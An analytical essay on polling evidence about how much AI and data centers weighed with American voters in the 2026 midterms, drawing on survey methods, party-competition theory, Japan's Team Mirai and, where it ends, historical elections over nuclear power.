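In the NBC poll, 90 percent of voters called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89 percent the cost of living, 74 percent the war in Iran and 73 percent immigration enforcement. Adding the share for AI and data centers brings the total to 382 percent, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major. The subheading of Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) nevertheless presented such answers as showing that data centers were "a top issue" for a majority of voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) was more careful, reporting that they were a major factor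 for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue.

Even when voters sincerely call an issue a "major factor", it may not have changed their vote. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A pollster could instead ask people whether they would have chosen someone else if not for the issue, but respondents would have to guess at that too.

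### Estimating importance from votes

Researchers can estimate how much an issue matters to voters without asking them directly. They ask people where they stand on a range of issues and whom they voted for, and work out where each candidate stands. They then use a statistical model to estimate how well closeness to a candidate on each issue predicts the vote, holding the other issues and party loyalty constant. Issues on which closeness strongly predicts the vote get large weights. Alvarez, Nagler and Bowler did this for the 1987 British election, using seven issues and three parties.

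The results depend on what else the model includes. In 1988, Krosnick tested whether closeness mattered more to people who called an issue important. As Leeper and Robison point out, the difference was statistically significant in eight of thirteen cases when the model contained only closeness and importance, but in only two after Krosnick added party loyalty and general ideology. Neither version is obviously right. Leaving out party loyalty may overstate an issue's influence, because some people vote out of habit, but including it may understate the influence of an issue that led people to join the party in the first place. Some people may also have taken their opinions from a candidate they already liked, as in Syracuse in 1972.

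Real elections also offer too few combinations of positions. If every candidate who wants to regulate AI also wants higher taxes on the rich, votes for them can't show which position attracted people. If both candidates say the same thing about AI, or nothing, there is no gap between them from which to estimate the issue's weight. The method can therefore measure only issues that politicians already disagree about, which Hanretty and colleagues consider perhaps its most serious fault.

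### Choosing between invented candidates

Researchers can solve that problem with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between invented candidates whose characteristics are assigned at random. One candidate might want strict rules on AI and low taxes, while another wants strict rules on AI and high taxes. With enough choices, researchers can estimate the effect of each position separately.

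Hanretty and colleagues used such an experiment to rank 34 policy issues in Britain. In January 2018, 6,070 people each gave their position on seven randomly chosen issues by picking one of five policies for each issue. They then saw three pairs of candidates, described only by their positions on three of those seven issues. For each pair, they said which candidate they would vote for or that they were not sure.

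A statistical model used these choices to estimate the distance between the five policies on each issue. The distance is large if people reject candidates who differ from them. To get an importance score, the researchers averaged the distance over all pairs of citizens:

importance = sum over all pairs of policies *j* and *k* of (share preferring *j*) × (share preferring *k*) × (distance between *j* and *k*)

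An issue scores highly only if people punish candidates they disagree with and also disagree with each other. Suppose there were only two policies, a distance of 2 apart. If the public split evenly between them, the score would be 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the public split 90 to 10, the score would be 0.36, even if each person cared just as much.

The death penalty scored highest at 0.85, just ahead of Britain's relationship to the European Union at 0.84. International trade scored lowest at 0.30. The European Union's high score is unsurprising, since Britain was then negotiating its departure. But Britain had abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969, and no major party had mentioned it in the 2017 campaign. Hanretty and colleagues argue that the death penalty could move votes about as much as the European Union if parties took opposing sides on it.

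Six months earlier, the same respondents had named their most important issue in an open question. Europe came first with 31 percent and terrorism second with 13 percent. There had been three terrorist attacks in Britain in the previous four months. Answers to the open question reflected what was in the news, while the experiment identified an issue that could matter if politicians took it up.

An issue can score low because most voters agree on it. Whether the NHS should be public or private ranked only 23rd of the 34 issues, with a score of 0.41, although respondents heavily punished candidates whose positions were far from their own. Almost 80 percent wanted very little or no private involvement, and fewer than 5 percent wanted partial or full privatization. A candidate who proposed selling the NHS would still lose a great many votes. AI was not among the 34 issues, but a rule on AI that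 nearly everyone favored could also score low because of that agreement.

Other conjoint experiments report a simpler measure, the average number of votes a candidate gains or loses by taking a position. That average can be zero even when the issue decides every vote, as it would be if half the public chose candidates only for supporting a policy and the other half only for opposing it. It can also hide a small issue public whose members care far more about the issue than everyone else does.

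The choices are still hypothetical. Hanretty and colleagues' respondents knew only three of each candidate's positions, so they may have given weight to issues they would ignore in a real election. Leeper and Robison gave their candidates a party, an age, a religion and an occupation. In their experiment, people were about 22 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party than one from the other party, while candidates who strongly opposed taxing the rich were about 8 points less likely to be chosen than those who strongly supported it. Neither experiment included a campaign or a candidate whom people already knew. An experiment without party labels can show that an issue could change votes, but it probably overstates how many votes the issue would change in an election.

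## How important voters say AI is

In American polls in 2026, the share of people who seemed to find AI important ranged from less than 1 percent to 91 percent, mostly because pollsters asked different questions. Some asked what the country's worst problem was, others asked which issues mattered to people's votes, and one asked only whether guardrails on AI (safety limits) were important.

The table lists the main results from lowest to highest. The two Pew Research Center figures come from *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), and the second row comes from Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported the Quinnipiac University figure, Gallup's October figure and the figure from AP-NORC, a polling center that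 the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Sample | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March to September | Adults, monthly | Technology is the country's most important problem (own words) | Under 0.5% in four months, 1% in three |
| Navigator Research, May 5–14 | 1,500 likely voters in battleground congressional districts | AI should be Congress's top priority (one choice from a list) | 1% |
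| Pew, July 6–12 | 1,793 adults | Technology or AI is the one issue they most want candidates to discuss (own words) | 2% |
| Napolitan News, May | 1,000 registered voters | Candidates' views on data centers are very important to their vote | 26% |
| Gallup, October 1–19 | Registered voters | Data center construction is extremely important to their vote for Congress | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October 8–12 | 1,119 adults | AI is among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
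| Pew, July 6–12 | 1,761 adults | They are very concerned about the role of AI in the economy | 49% |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Guardrails on AI are important | 91% |

### Why the figures differ so much

Respondents can agree that guardrails on AI are important without giving anything up. Quinnipiac also asked about a tradeoff, and 86 percent still supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. But many people would welcome slower development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) takes its title from the result of a September AP-NORC survey. Choosing a candidate based on AI could mean giving up something people do want, such as the better candidate on health care.

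Fewer people rate AI as important when a question mentions voting. In the September survey, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. A few weeks later, only 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues in their vote. There was no such drop for the cost of living. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters wanted Congress to make lowering it one of the highest priorities. Eighty-four percent counted it among the most important issues in their vote. The priority question about AI set a lower bar than the one about the cost of living, since people could want the government to prioritize something without ranking it among the highest priorities. That probably explains part of the drop for AI.

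AP-NORC let people count several issues as important, and on average they counted more than three of the five that EconoTimes reports. The 35 percent may also describe registered voters rather than all 1,119 adults. The article that reports it gives 64 percent for the war in Iran, while EconoTimes' *Poll Finds Economy and Cost of Living Tie as Top Midterm Issues* (2026), apparently about the same poll, gives 62 percent among all adults. A two-point difference would hardly matter here.

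Gallup's 30 percent covers only voters who care about the construction of data centers, so they are not simply the most committed of the 35 percent who care about AI. A farmer who has never used a chatbot may care a great deal about the data center next door, while a programmer who fears losing work to AI may not care where companies build them.

Far more Americans oppose data centers than vote on the issue. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their area, including 48 percent who strongly opposed it. In October, 30 percent called data center construction extremely important to their vote, while only 3 percent in TrueDot's survey that month called data centers the most important issue in their vote. The samples were different, but the results are consistent with many people holding a strong opinion on data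 centers and few putting the issue first.

The lowest figures come from questions about a single top problem or priority, where respondents have to choose AI over the cost of living. Pew's July survey shows how much listing an issue as an option can raise its share. Pew asked half the sample to name, in their own words, the one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. The other half chose from the economy, health care, immigration, foreign policy and education, or named something else. Health care got 4 percent without the list and 19 percent with it, while education got 1 percent and 5 percent. The list helped partly by giving an answer to people who had none of their own. Without the list, 27 percent did not name an issue, compared with 2 percent with it.

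Pew did not put AI on the list. If being listed had helped AI as much as it helped health care and education, its share would have risen from 2 percent to roughly 10 percent. But Navigator Research did list AI in May, and only 1 percent chose it. Its list was longer than Pew's and its question was about priorities for Congress, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, listing AI does not seem to be enough to make many people put it first.

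The conflict with Iran scored almost as low on the Navigator list, at 2 percent. Yet in October 64 percent counted the war among the most important issues in their vote, and 47 percent told Gallup that it was extremely important. The war does not seem to have become much more prominent in between, since the share who named war in the Middle East as the country's most important problem rose only from 5 percent in May to 7 percent in September. More likely, the war was many people's second or third issue, which a question that allows only one choice does not record, and the same could be true of AI.

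The wording of a question affects the results even when people answer in their own words. In July, 2 percent named technology or AI in Pew's poll and under half a percent named technology in Gallup's, even though Gallup accepts more than one answer and Pew wanted only one. The gap is probably too large to be chance. Gallup asks about problems, and a person may want to hear candidates discuss AI without thinking it the country's worst problem. Few readers will have noticed Pew's figure, because the published chart included only issues that at least 4 percent of registered voters had named.

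### AI compared with other issues

Question wording changes these percentages so much that comparing AI with other issues is more informative than any one figure. The next table compares AI with four other issues. In the last column, the education and immigration figures come from *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026), which reports the share of registered voters who called each issue very important to their vote in a Pew survey from September 28 to October 4. The AI figure comes from AP-NORC. Both pollsters asked about the economy and health care and got almost identical results, so their questions seem roughly comparable.

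| Issue | Gallup, own words, September | Pew, own words, July | Direct question, autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 31% | 27% | 84% (Pew), 85% (AP-NORC) |
| Health care | 3% | 4% | 68% (Pew), 69% (AP-NORC) |
| Education | 1% | 1% | 62% (Pew) |
| Immigration | 10% | 7% | 59% (Pew) |
| AI | 1% | 2% | 35% (AP-NORC) |

Gallup's figure for the economy combines all economic problems, and its figure for AI is again the technology category.

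The gap between the 1 percent of voters who name AI unprompted and the 35 percent who call it very important is not unusual. Hardly anyone names education unprompted, yet 62 percent of voters call it very important. Few people mention most issues other than the economy when they have to come up with issues themselves.

Slightly fewer voters call immigration very important than say the same of education, but about seven to ten times as many name it in their own words. Immigration is the top issue for a sizable group. AI is neither broadly important to voters nor the top issue for a large group. Few people name it, and on the direct questions it is 24 points behind immigration and 27 behind education.

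An issue may influence politicians even if few people name it in answer to an open question. In September, less than half a percent of Americans named guns as the most important problem, yet Bouton and colleagues found that voters committed to the issue seem to have influenced Democratic senators' votes. The 1 percent figure for technology doesn't show that the people who named it would have the same effect.

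AI ranks higher when people say how worried they are. In Pew's July survey, 49 percent were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy and another 31 percent were somewhat concerned. More people were very concerned about the cost of health care (69 percent), food and consumer prices (66 percent), and the price of electricity (54 percent). Fewer were very concerned about job seekers being unable to find work (44 percent) or the stock market (18 percent). The question covered only the economy, so it left out people who worry about AI mainly for other reasons, such as children or safety.

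These answers suggest that concern about AI had spread beyond specialists by the summer of 2026, and that AI ranked low in the open-ended questions more because voters put other problems first than because they were indifferent to it. The answers don't show how much AI affects people's votes.

### Changes over time

Gallup's monthly figures show no clear growth during the 2026 campaign. The 1 percent for technology in August and September matched April's figure. Allowing for rounding, the average from March to September was between 0.2 and 0.9 percent. Seven polls in a row are unlikely to have missed a large group.

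Other series on AI began too late to show when it started to matter to voters. Navigator Research has no figure for AI in any of four earlier surveys, from February 2025 to February 2026. Daniller and colleagues could compare the July results for food prices and jobs with results going back to 2021, but they had only the July result for the role of AI in the economy.

In June 2018, Pew asked a nearly identical open question by telephone about the one issue people would most like candidates to discuss. Its staff sorted the answers into about thirty categories, some as small as 1 percent, such as trade and Russian interference in elections, but none was for technology. Some answers about technology may have been counted under "Other", which made up 10 percent. The 2 percent for technology or AI in 2026 is therefore probably an increase from a very low level.

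Opinion about data centers seems to have changed faster. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* cites a September 2025 poll by the news site Heatmap, in which 44 percent supported building data centers and 42 percent opposed it. In 2026, 64 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about their electricity rates. Someone who supports data centers but wants companies to build them slowly could belong to both the 44 percent and the 64 percent, so comparing the two polls overstates the change. Quinnipiac's result also suggests a shift, with 72 percent against a data center in their community and 21 percent in favor, but opposition to one nearby is normally greater than opposition in general.

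Concern about AI's effects on the environment also grew over the year, according to another AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of people who named technology as the country's most important problem barely changed. People can come to view an issue more negatively without ranking it above others, particularly in a year of war and high prices.

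### Democrats, Republicans and congressional staff

Democrats were somewhat more worried about AI than Republicans in Pew's July survey, but the gap was smaller than for health care, housing and food costs. The parties differed more on data centers. Kiley and colleagues report that 61 percent of registered voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in their area, and 8 percent liked them. Seventy-five percent of Democratic voters disliked such officials, compared with 44 percent of Republican voters. Fourteen percent of Republican voters liked them, and the rest had no strong feeling either way.

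Both parties' voters therefore leaned the same way, unlike on immigration. A candidate who backed a local data center in 2026 could expect to annoy many more people than they pleased, even in a Republican area. But voters who dislike something about an official may still not vote for the other party.

Part of the difference between the parties may have little to do with AI. In Gallup's October survey, Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Supporters of Democratic candidates were also 17 points more likely than supporters of Republican candidates to tell Pew that they were extremely motivated to vote. People who are angry with the government and eager to vote may rate nearly every issue highly, so a higher Democratic rating for AI would not by itself make AI a Democratic issue.

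When Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would be most important to Americans in the midterms, only 6 percent chose AI or data centers, compared with 93 percent for inflation and the cost of living, 74 percent for the economy and 37 percent for health care. The parties differed little on AI, which 7 percent of Democratic staffers and 5 percent of Republican staffers chose. They differed more on health care, which 55 percent of Democratic staffers and 20 percent of Republican staffers chose. Democratic staffers apparently expected voters to care about an issue on which their party was strong, and neither party's staffers saw AI as that kind of issue.

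The 6 percent isn't directly comparable with AP-NORC's 35 percent, because the staffers could choose only three issues and most used two of those on the cost of living and the economy. They were also guessing what other people thought, and may have guessed badly. Only 5 percent of staffers chose voting rights or protecting democracy, yet 73 percent of registered voters told Pew in the autumn that the future of democracy was very important to their vote. Still, staffers help decide what members of Congress talk about. If they believe voters don't care about AI, voters will hear less about where candidates stand on it.

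### A minor issue or an underrated one

These polls can be read as showing that AI was a minor issue in 2026. One or two percent of people put it first, whether or not the pollster offered it as an option. AI ranked far behind the economy, health care and the war even in AP-NORC's poll, where the question gave it a better chance of being mentioned. It also competed with voters' opinions of the president, who was not on the ballot. In Pew's autumn survey, 44 percent of registered voters considered their vote for Congress a vote against Donald Trump and 19 percent considered it a vote for him, which leaves about a third for whom he was not much of a factor.

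The other reading is that AI had become a second-tier issue, which open-ended questions are bad at detecting. About a third of voters said AI mattered in their choice, and nearly as many called data center construction extremely important. Brookings goes further and calls data centers a top issue, but the polls it cites measure opposition to construction and worry about electricity rates, not how much these issues affect votes.

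The second reading is right about the open questions, as the figures for education and health care show, but it puts AI too high by calling it a second-rank issue. AI was probably a third-rank issue for the electorate as a whole and a leading one for very few voters. Health care, education, immigration and foreign policy all scored between 57 and 68 percent in Pew's autumn survey, and AI's 35 percent would put it well below them. People also tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it, so the share who gave AI real weight may well be less than a third.

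Even a small share of voters who put AI first could matter in a close race. If 2 percent of voters put AI first and a quarter of them switched candidates because of it, all in the same direction, the margin would shift by 1 point, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. The larger group of voters who give AI some weight could have as much effect. If they made up 35 percent of voters and only one in fifty of them switched in the same direction, 0.7 percent of votes would move and the margin would shift by 1.4 points.

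None of the polls in the first table measures how many people would switch, but Pew's July survey suggests a limit on how many could have crossed party lines for any reason. Among registered voters, 3 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners planned to vote for a Democrat for Congress, and 2 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners planned to vote for a Republican. Another 15 percent of the Republican group and 7 percent of the Democratic group were unsure. If AI was going to move votes between the parties in November, it had to do so mainly among these undecided voters, many of whom were also worried about prices and the war.

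## How parties turn a public worry into a choice between candidates

To vote on AI, an undecided voter has to see a difference between the candidates. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI in October and only 12 percent wanted less. Majorities of Democrats (74 percent), Republicans (61 percent) and independents (56 percent) wanted more. If both candidates promise the stricter rules these majorities want, or neither mentions AI, even a voter who worries about AI more than anything else has to choose on other grounds, such as prices or the president.

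An issue can affect an election even when voters agree on the goal. In 1963 the political scientist Donald Stokes used the term "valence issues" for issues on which nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as prosperity or honest government. Presidents lose votes in recessions, for example, because people blame the party in power. A shared worry about AI could affect elections in the same way if many voters blamed one party for the harm or trusted the other more to prevent it.

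Few swing voters saw a difference between the parties on AI in 2026. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues* (2026), a June survey of 1,086 adult citizens, asked which party did a better job on each of 28 issues. On AI, 79 percent of independents said that the parties were about the same or that they weren't sure, compared with 52 percent on the economy.

### How an issue comes to divide the parties

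Parties usually start to divide over an issue because some politician expects to gain from raising it. Edward Carmines and James Stimson, in *Issue Evolution* (1989), argue that politicians who are losing on the existing issues have the most reason to look for a new one. The winners would rather keep competing on the existing issues. Most new issues fail to divide the parties because rivals don't respond or the public loses interest.

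Race is their main example of a new division that lasted. Until the early 1960s, Republicans in Congress supported civil rights at least as strongly as Democrats, many of whom were southern segregationists. Then in 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, pushed through the Civil Rights Act, and Barry Goldwater, that year's Republican presidential nominee, voted against it in the Senate.

The public quickly noticed the parties' differences on civil rights. *Chain Reaction* (1991), by Thomas and Mary Edsall, compares answers to a survey question about which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing. In 1962, about 23 percent said the Democrats, 21 percent said the Republicans and 56 percent saw no difference. In 1964, 60 percent said the Democrats and 7 percent said the Republicans.

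The 1962 figures look much like those for AI in July 2026. In the Pew survey that Daniller and colleagues describe, 22 percent of adults agreed with the Democratic Party on AI policy, 23 percent with the Republican Party and 51 percent with neither. That was the largest "neither" share among the survey's twelve issues, ahead of the budget deficit at 33 percent. The 1962 and 2026 questions aren't equivalent, because people who saw "no difference" in 1962 may have liked both parties. Still, the change by 1964 suggests that the even split on AI could end within one election cycle if the parties' leaders took clearly opposite sides. They have not yet had a fight over AI as visible as the one over the Civil Rights Act.

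Whether parties divide over an issue depends on how rivals respond to the politician who raises it. Bonnie Meguid studied this in *Competition Between Unequals* (2005), using the election results of green and radical right parties in Western Europe from the 1970s through the 1990s. A large party can ignore a newcomer's issue, which tells voters that the issue isn't worth their attention. It can copy the newcomer's position, which draws attention to the issue but gives voters who care about it a reason to stay with the large party. Or it can oppose the newcomer's position, which also draws attention to the issue and confirms that the newcomer is the party for voters who care about it.

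Meguid found that newcomers tended to lose votes when large parties ignored or copied them and to gain votes when large parties opposed them. A large party may therefore oppose a newcomer to help it grow, if the newcomer takes most of its votes from the large party's main rival. Copying works best early, before voters associate the issue with the newcomer.

In Britain, for example, the Green Party won about 15 percent of the vote in the 1989 European Parliament election. The Conservatives and Labour both began to talk more about the environment, and in the 1992 general election the Greens won less than 1 percent. The large parties' shift gave voters who cared about the environment less reason to leave them. It can't explain the whole fall, because people are more willing to cast a protest vote in a European election than when they are choosing a government.

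A party that keeps working on an issue the other neglects may come to own it, meaning that voters think that party handles the issue better. John Petrocik developed this idea in a 1996 article on American presidential elections, arguing that candidates gain more by getting people to vote on the issues their party already owns than by changing people's minds about an issue. In Pew's July survey, Democrats led by 14 points on health care and on the environment, while Republicans led by 14 points on crime.

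Petrocik also described a temporary advantage, which he compared to a lease. When things go badly under one party, the other gains an edge on the issue, whatever its own record. The Democrats seem to have gained little such advantage on AI under President Trump. In September 2026, as Labow reports, only 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI, but just 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job than the Republicans. Another 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

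In the last step, once ordinary supporters know where the parties stand, some change their opinion to match their party and others change parties. According to Carmines and Stimson, party activists do this first and the wider public follows over many years, partly because young people join the party that suits them.

### Easy and hard issues

Sorting happens more easily on issues that people can judge without studying them. In an earlier article, *The Two Faces of Issue Voting* (1980), Carmines and Stimson distinguished easy issues from hard ones. An easy issue is more symbolic than technical, concerns what the government should achieve rather than how, and has long been part of politics. People can answer it with a gut feeling, whereas a hard issue requires them to work out which policy would achieve what they want.

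Their examples came from the 1972 presidential election. Racial desegregation was an easy issue, and people who knew little about politics were about as likely to base their vote on it as people who knew a lot. Vietnam was a hard issue by then, because both candidates promised to end the war but disagreed about how. Politically informed people were more likely to base their vote on it. A hard issue can still matter a good deal to voters. In Meier and Campbell's study of voters around Syracuse that year, more people met the conditions for issue voting on Vietnam than on any other issue.

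AI policy includes both easy and hard issues. A dispute about a data center at the edge of town is easy, even for people who know little about data centers. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) describes a January 2026 poll in which roughly a quarter of respondents did not know what a data center was or were wrong about its main function, including some who thought it was a place to play virtual reality games. These respondents could still have a firm view about their electricity bills. How much outside testing a developer should have to pass before releasing a new model is a hard question for almost everyone.

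Keeping AI under human control seems like an easy issue for voters because it is a goal they have a gut feeling about. But large majorities in both parties share that goal, so it doesn't help voters choose between candidates. Candidates are more likely to disagree about the means, such as licenses, audits or limits on computing power, and these tend to be hard issues because few voters can judge them. To make human control affect how people vote, a politician would have to tie it to something simpler, perhaps by accusing an opponent of voting with the AI companies.

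### Choosing a candidate or following one

If the parties did take opposite sides on AI, opinions about AI would soon match votes more closely, but that would not prove that AI had changed any votes. Gabriel Lenz examined this problem in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated surveys of the same people.

In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore attacked the plan. As the campaign went on, people's views of the plan increasingly matched their choice of candidate. If this were issue voting, people who had liked the plan at the start should have moved toward Bush, and people who had disliked it toward Gore.

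Lenz found that few voters switched to the candidate who shared their view on a policy. Voters' views moved closer to their candidate's mainly because people learned where the candidates stood and then adopted the position of the one they already preferred. He found much the same on other policies and in other countries. But people who thought the economy was doing badly did turn against the party in power. This evidence suggests that voters judge politicians more by results than by policy.

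Other studies give voters' own opinions a larger role. Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman (2006) tracked Americans' views on abortion, government services and aid to Black Americans from 1992 to 1996. Among people who knew the parties differed on an issue, those who did not think it important tended to change their opinion to fit their party, while those who did were more likely to change parties. People who saw no difference between the parties did neither.

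John Bullock (2011) ran experiments in which people read about a policy and learned which party supported it. When the description was detailed enough, it affected their opinions at least as much as the parties' positions did. Michael Tesler (2015) argued that people vote on firmly held attitudes, such as those about race and religion, when a campaign raises those subjects, and that they follow leaders mostly on issues where their views are weaker.

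These findings can be reconciled because party cues, or signals of where a party stands, have the most influence on people who know little about a policy and don't feel strongly about it. That probably describes most of the public on AI. A clear split between the parties would give the few people who care a great deal about AI a reason to switch parties, but it would also lead many others to adopt their own party's view. If Republican leaders campaigned against regulating AI, the share of Republicans who want more regulation (61 percent) might well shrink before many of them voted for a Democrat.

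Opinions about data centers may already respond to party cues. In its January poll of 2,093 adults for POLITICO, the polling company Public First asked about data centers in two ways. One question described a plan to build more of them in the United States, and the other described a push by Trump to build them across the country to develop AI models.

| Group | Support for a plan to build more | Support for a push by Trump |
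|---|---|---|
| Harris voters in 2024 | 49% | 28% |
| Undecided midterm voters | 36% | 15% |
| Men | 58% | 46% |
| Women | 41% | 26% |

The second question differed from the first by mentioning both Trump and AI. The political scientist Barry Rabe told Plautz and Marshall that both probably put people off, but that Trump's name seemed to matter most to Democrats and undecided voters, whose support fell furthest. Plautz and Marshall don't report whether each version went to a different, randomly chosen group. If the same people answered both, some may have noticed the contrast and reacted to it. The poll is therefore suggestive, but it can't separate dislike of Trump from dislike of AI.

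### No party owned AI in 2026

Pollsters asked several times in 2026 which party people preferred on AI. In April, a Fox News poll had the Democrats slightly ahead (Fox News, 2026). In September, the Republicans were slightly ahead in a New York Times/Siena poll, reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Both leads were within the margin of error. The last column of the table is 100 minus the two parties' shares, so it includes people who gave no answer.

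| Source and month | What the poll asked | Democrats | Republicans | Named neither party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April | Which would handle AI better | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| YouGov, June | Which does a better job on AI | 17% | 17% | 66% |
| Daniller and colleagues, July | Which they agree with on AI policy | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| Rothschild, September | Which they trust more on AI | 40% | 42% | 18% |
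| Labow, September | Which they trust to do a better job on AI | 23% | 21% | 56% |

The parties were nearly level in every poll, but the share of people who chose either party ranged from 34 to 97 percent. When people have no easy way to decline to choose, they seem to fall back on their usual party. In the Fox News poll, 84 percent of Republicans chose the Republicans on AI. When YouGov let people answer "about the same" or "not sure", only 40 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats chose their own party. On the economy, 80 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats in the same YouGov poll chose their own party.

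Young adults show the same pattern. Democrats led on AI by 32 points among voters under 30 in the Times/Siena poll, but by only 2 points among adults under 30 in YouGov's survey, where most of that age group chose neither party. The samples and dates differ, but the larger lead probably reflects how young people vote more than what they think of either party's AI policy.

Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a "significant advantage" for Democrats a week after the Times/Siena poll came out, though only subscribers can see its size. Even a real lead would mean little if most of it disappeared when people could say "neither". In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on every issue except AI, including by 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit, so their general advantage in September did not extend to AI.

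The parties had given voters little basis for choosing between them on AI. According to Rothschild, Trump wanted to develop AI as fast as possible, other Republicans took more qualified positions, and Democrats called the issue urgent without agreeing on what to do. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) described candidates of both parties becoming AI skeptics as opposition to data centers grew. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, agreed on almost nothing except keeping phones out of schools.

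Republican voters did not simply follow Trump on AI. The most detailed evidence is *Trump and AI* (2026), a September poll of 1,007 likely voters whose one page of results names no pollster or sponsor. It found that 77 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and another 42 percent weren't sure. When asked for their own priority, 73 percent of Republicans chose safety and 18 percent chose innovation, while 42 percent thought Trump put innovation first and 28 percent thought he put safety first.

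Many Republicans therefore either disagreed with Trump on AI or didn't know his position. If he campaigned on it, some might move toward his view once they learned what it was, while others might hold it against him. The poll can't show which group would be larger.

Democrats disagreed less about whether to regulate AI than about how hard to fight for regulation. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, published a poll to press the party's leaders in Congress, Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, to oppose a ban on state AI laws without compromise. It complained that Jeffries had said nobody had brought the issue to him yet. But opposing the technology companies would not by itself set Democrats apart. By the group's own figures, 81 percent of Democratic voters and 74 percent of Republican voters thought that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy.

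Democrats seem to worry more about AI than Republicans do, though how much more depends on the poll, and some of these differences could grow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in September 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the September survey that Labow describes, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high* reports a smaller gap in another poll, 77 to 68 percent.

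Labow also found that the two parties' supporters gave similar priority to human control of AI, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. A politician who wanted to make AI partisan could tie it to the environment, an issue voters already associate with Democrats. That would probably make AI a more familiar choice for voters, but the argument could become another one about climate policy.

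### A new party in Japan

In Japan, a new party has taken up the subject directly. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and writer, ran for governor of Tokyo as an independent in 2024 and founded Team Mirai ("Team Future") in May 2025. The centrist party wants to use digital tools to involve citizens in government decisions. Two months later, it won one seat in the upper house of parliament, which went to Anno. By 2026 it also held 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, though it had only about 2,600 members and no seats in prefectural or local assemblies.

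Team Mirai appeals to people who are hopeful about technology, so its success is weak evidence about whether fear of AI can win votes. The results also don't show how many supporters chose the party for its technology policies, since they were voting for its other positions too. They do show that a party can put technology at the center of its identity and win seats within a year. If Meguid is right, the larger Japanese parties could now weaken Team Mirai by copying its most popular ideas, which would be easy with one as uncontroversial as better government software.

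Japan's voting system made this much easier than it would be in the United States. Anno won one of the 50 upper house seats that parties share in proportion to their national vote, so about 2 percent of the vote is enough for a seat. A party with 2 percent in every American congressional district would win no seats. American politicians who want to make AI an issue therefore mostly have to do it inside one of the two large parties. Their best opportunity is often a party primary, where voters can choose a candidate based on AI without abandoning their party.

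## Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and the internet as election issues

Nuclear power is one of the few technologies over which parties have openly fought elections. In Sweden in 1976 and in the German state of Baden-Württemberg in 2011, the issue helped remove parties that had governed for decades. In Japan in 2012, most voters wanted to give up nuclear power, yet the party least willing to do so won by a landslide. Nuclear weapons and internet regulation have also drawn many people into politics, but usually with less effect on who won elections.

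### Sweden and Austria

Sweden's parliament approved the country's first eleven reactors unanimously and with little discussion, according to the Laka Foundation, a Dutch group that documents nuclear energy. In 1973 parliament agreed to a pause on new reactors after Birgitta Hambraeus, a Centre Party MP, demanded it. The Centre Party had begun as a farmers' party but was attracting more city dwellers and environmentalists, and opposition to nuclear power became one of its main causes.

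By 1976 the parties had taken sides on nuclear power, but not along left-right lines. The Social Democrats, who had governed for 44 years, and the Conservatives both supported it. The Liberals wanted fewer plants, the Communists were divided, and the Centre Party was opposed. Polls showed that a significant minority of Social Democratic voters disagreed with their party, so its leaders preferred not to raise the subject. Petersson (1978) writes in *The 1976 Election* that the issue seemed forgotten a month before the election.

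On August 25, 1976, less than four weeks before Sweden's election, the Centre Party's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, said at a press conference that the country could dismantle all its nuclear plants by 1985. He promised never to join a government that started up another one. Nuclear power dominated the rest of the campaign. The Centre Party had been doing badly in the polls, but the issue won it votes from the Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives, and it finished only one percentage point below its 1973 result. The Social Democrats also fell by about a point, to 42.7 percent, and the three non-socialist parties took office.

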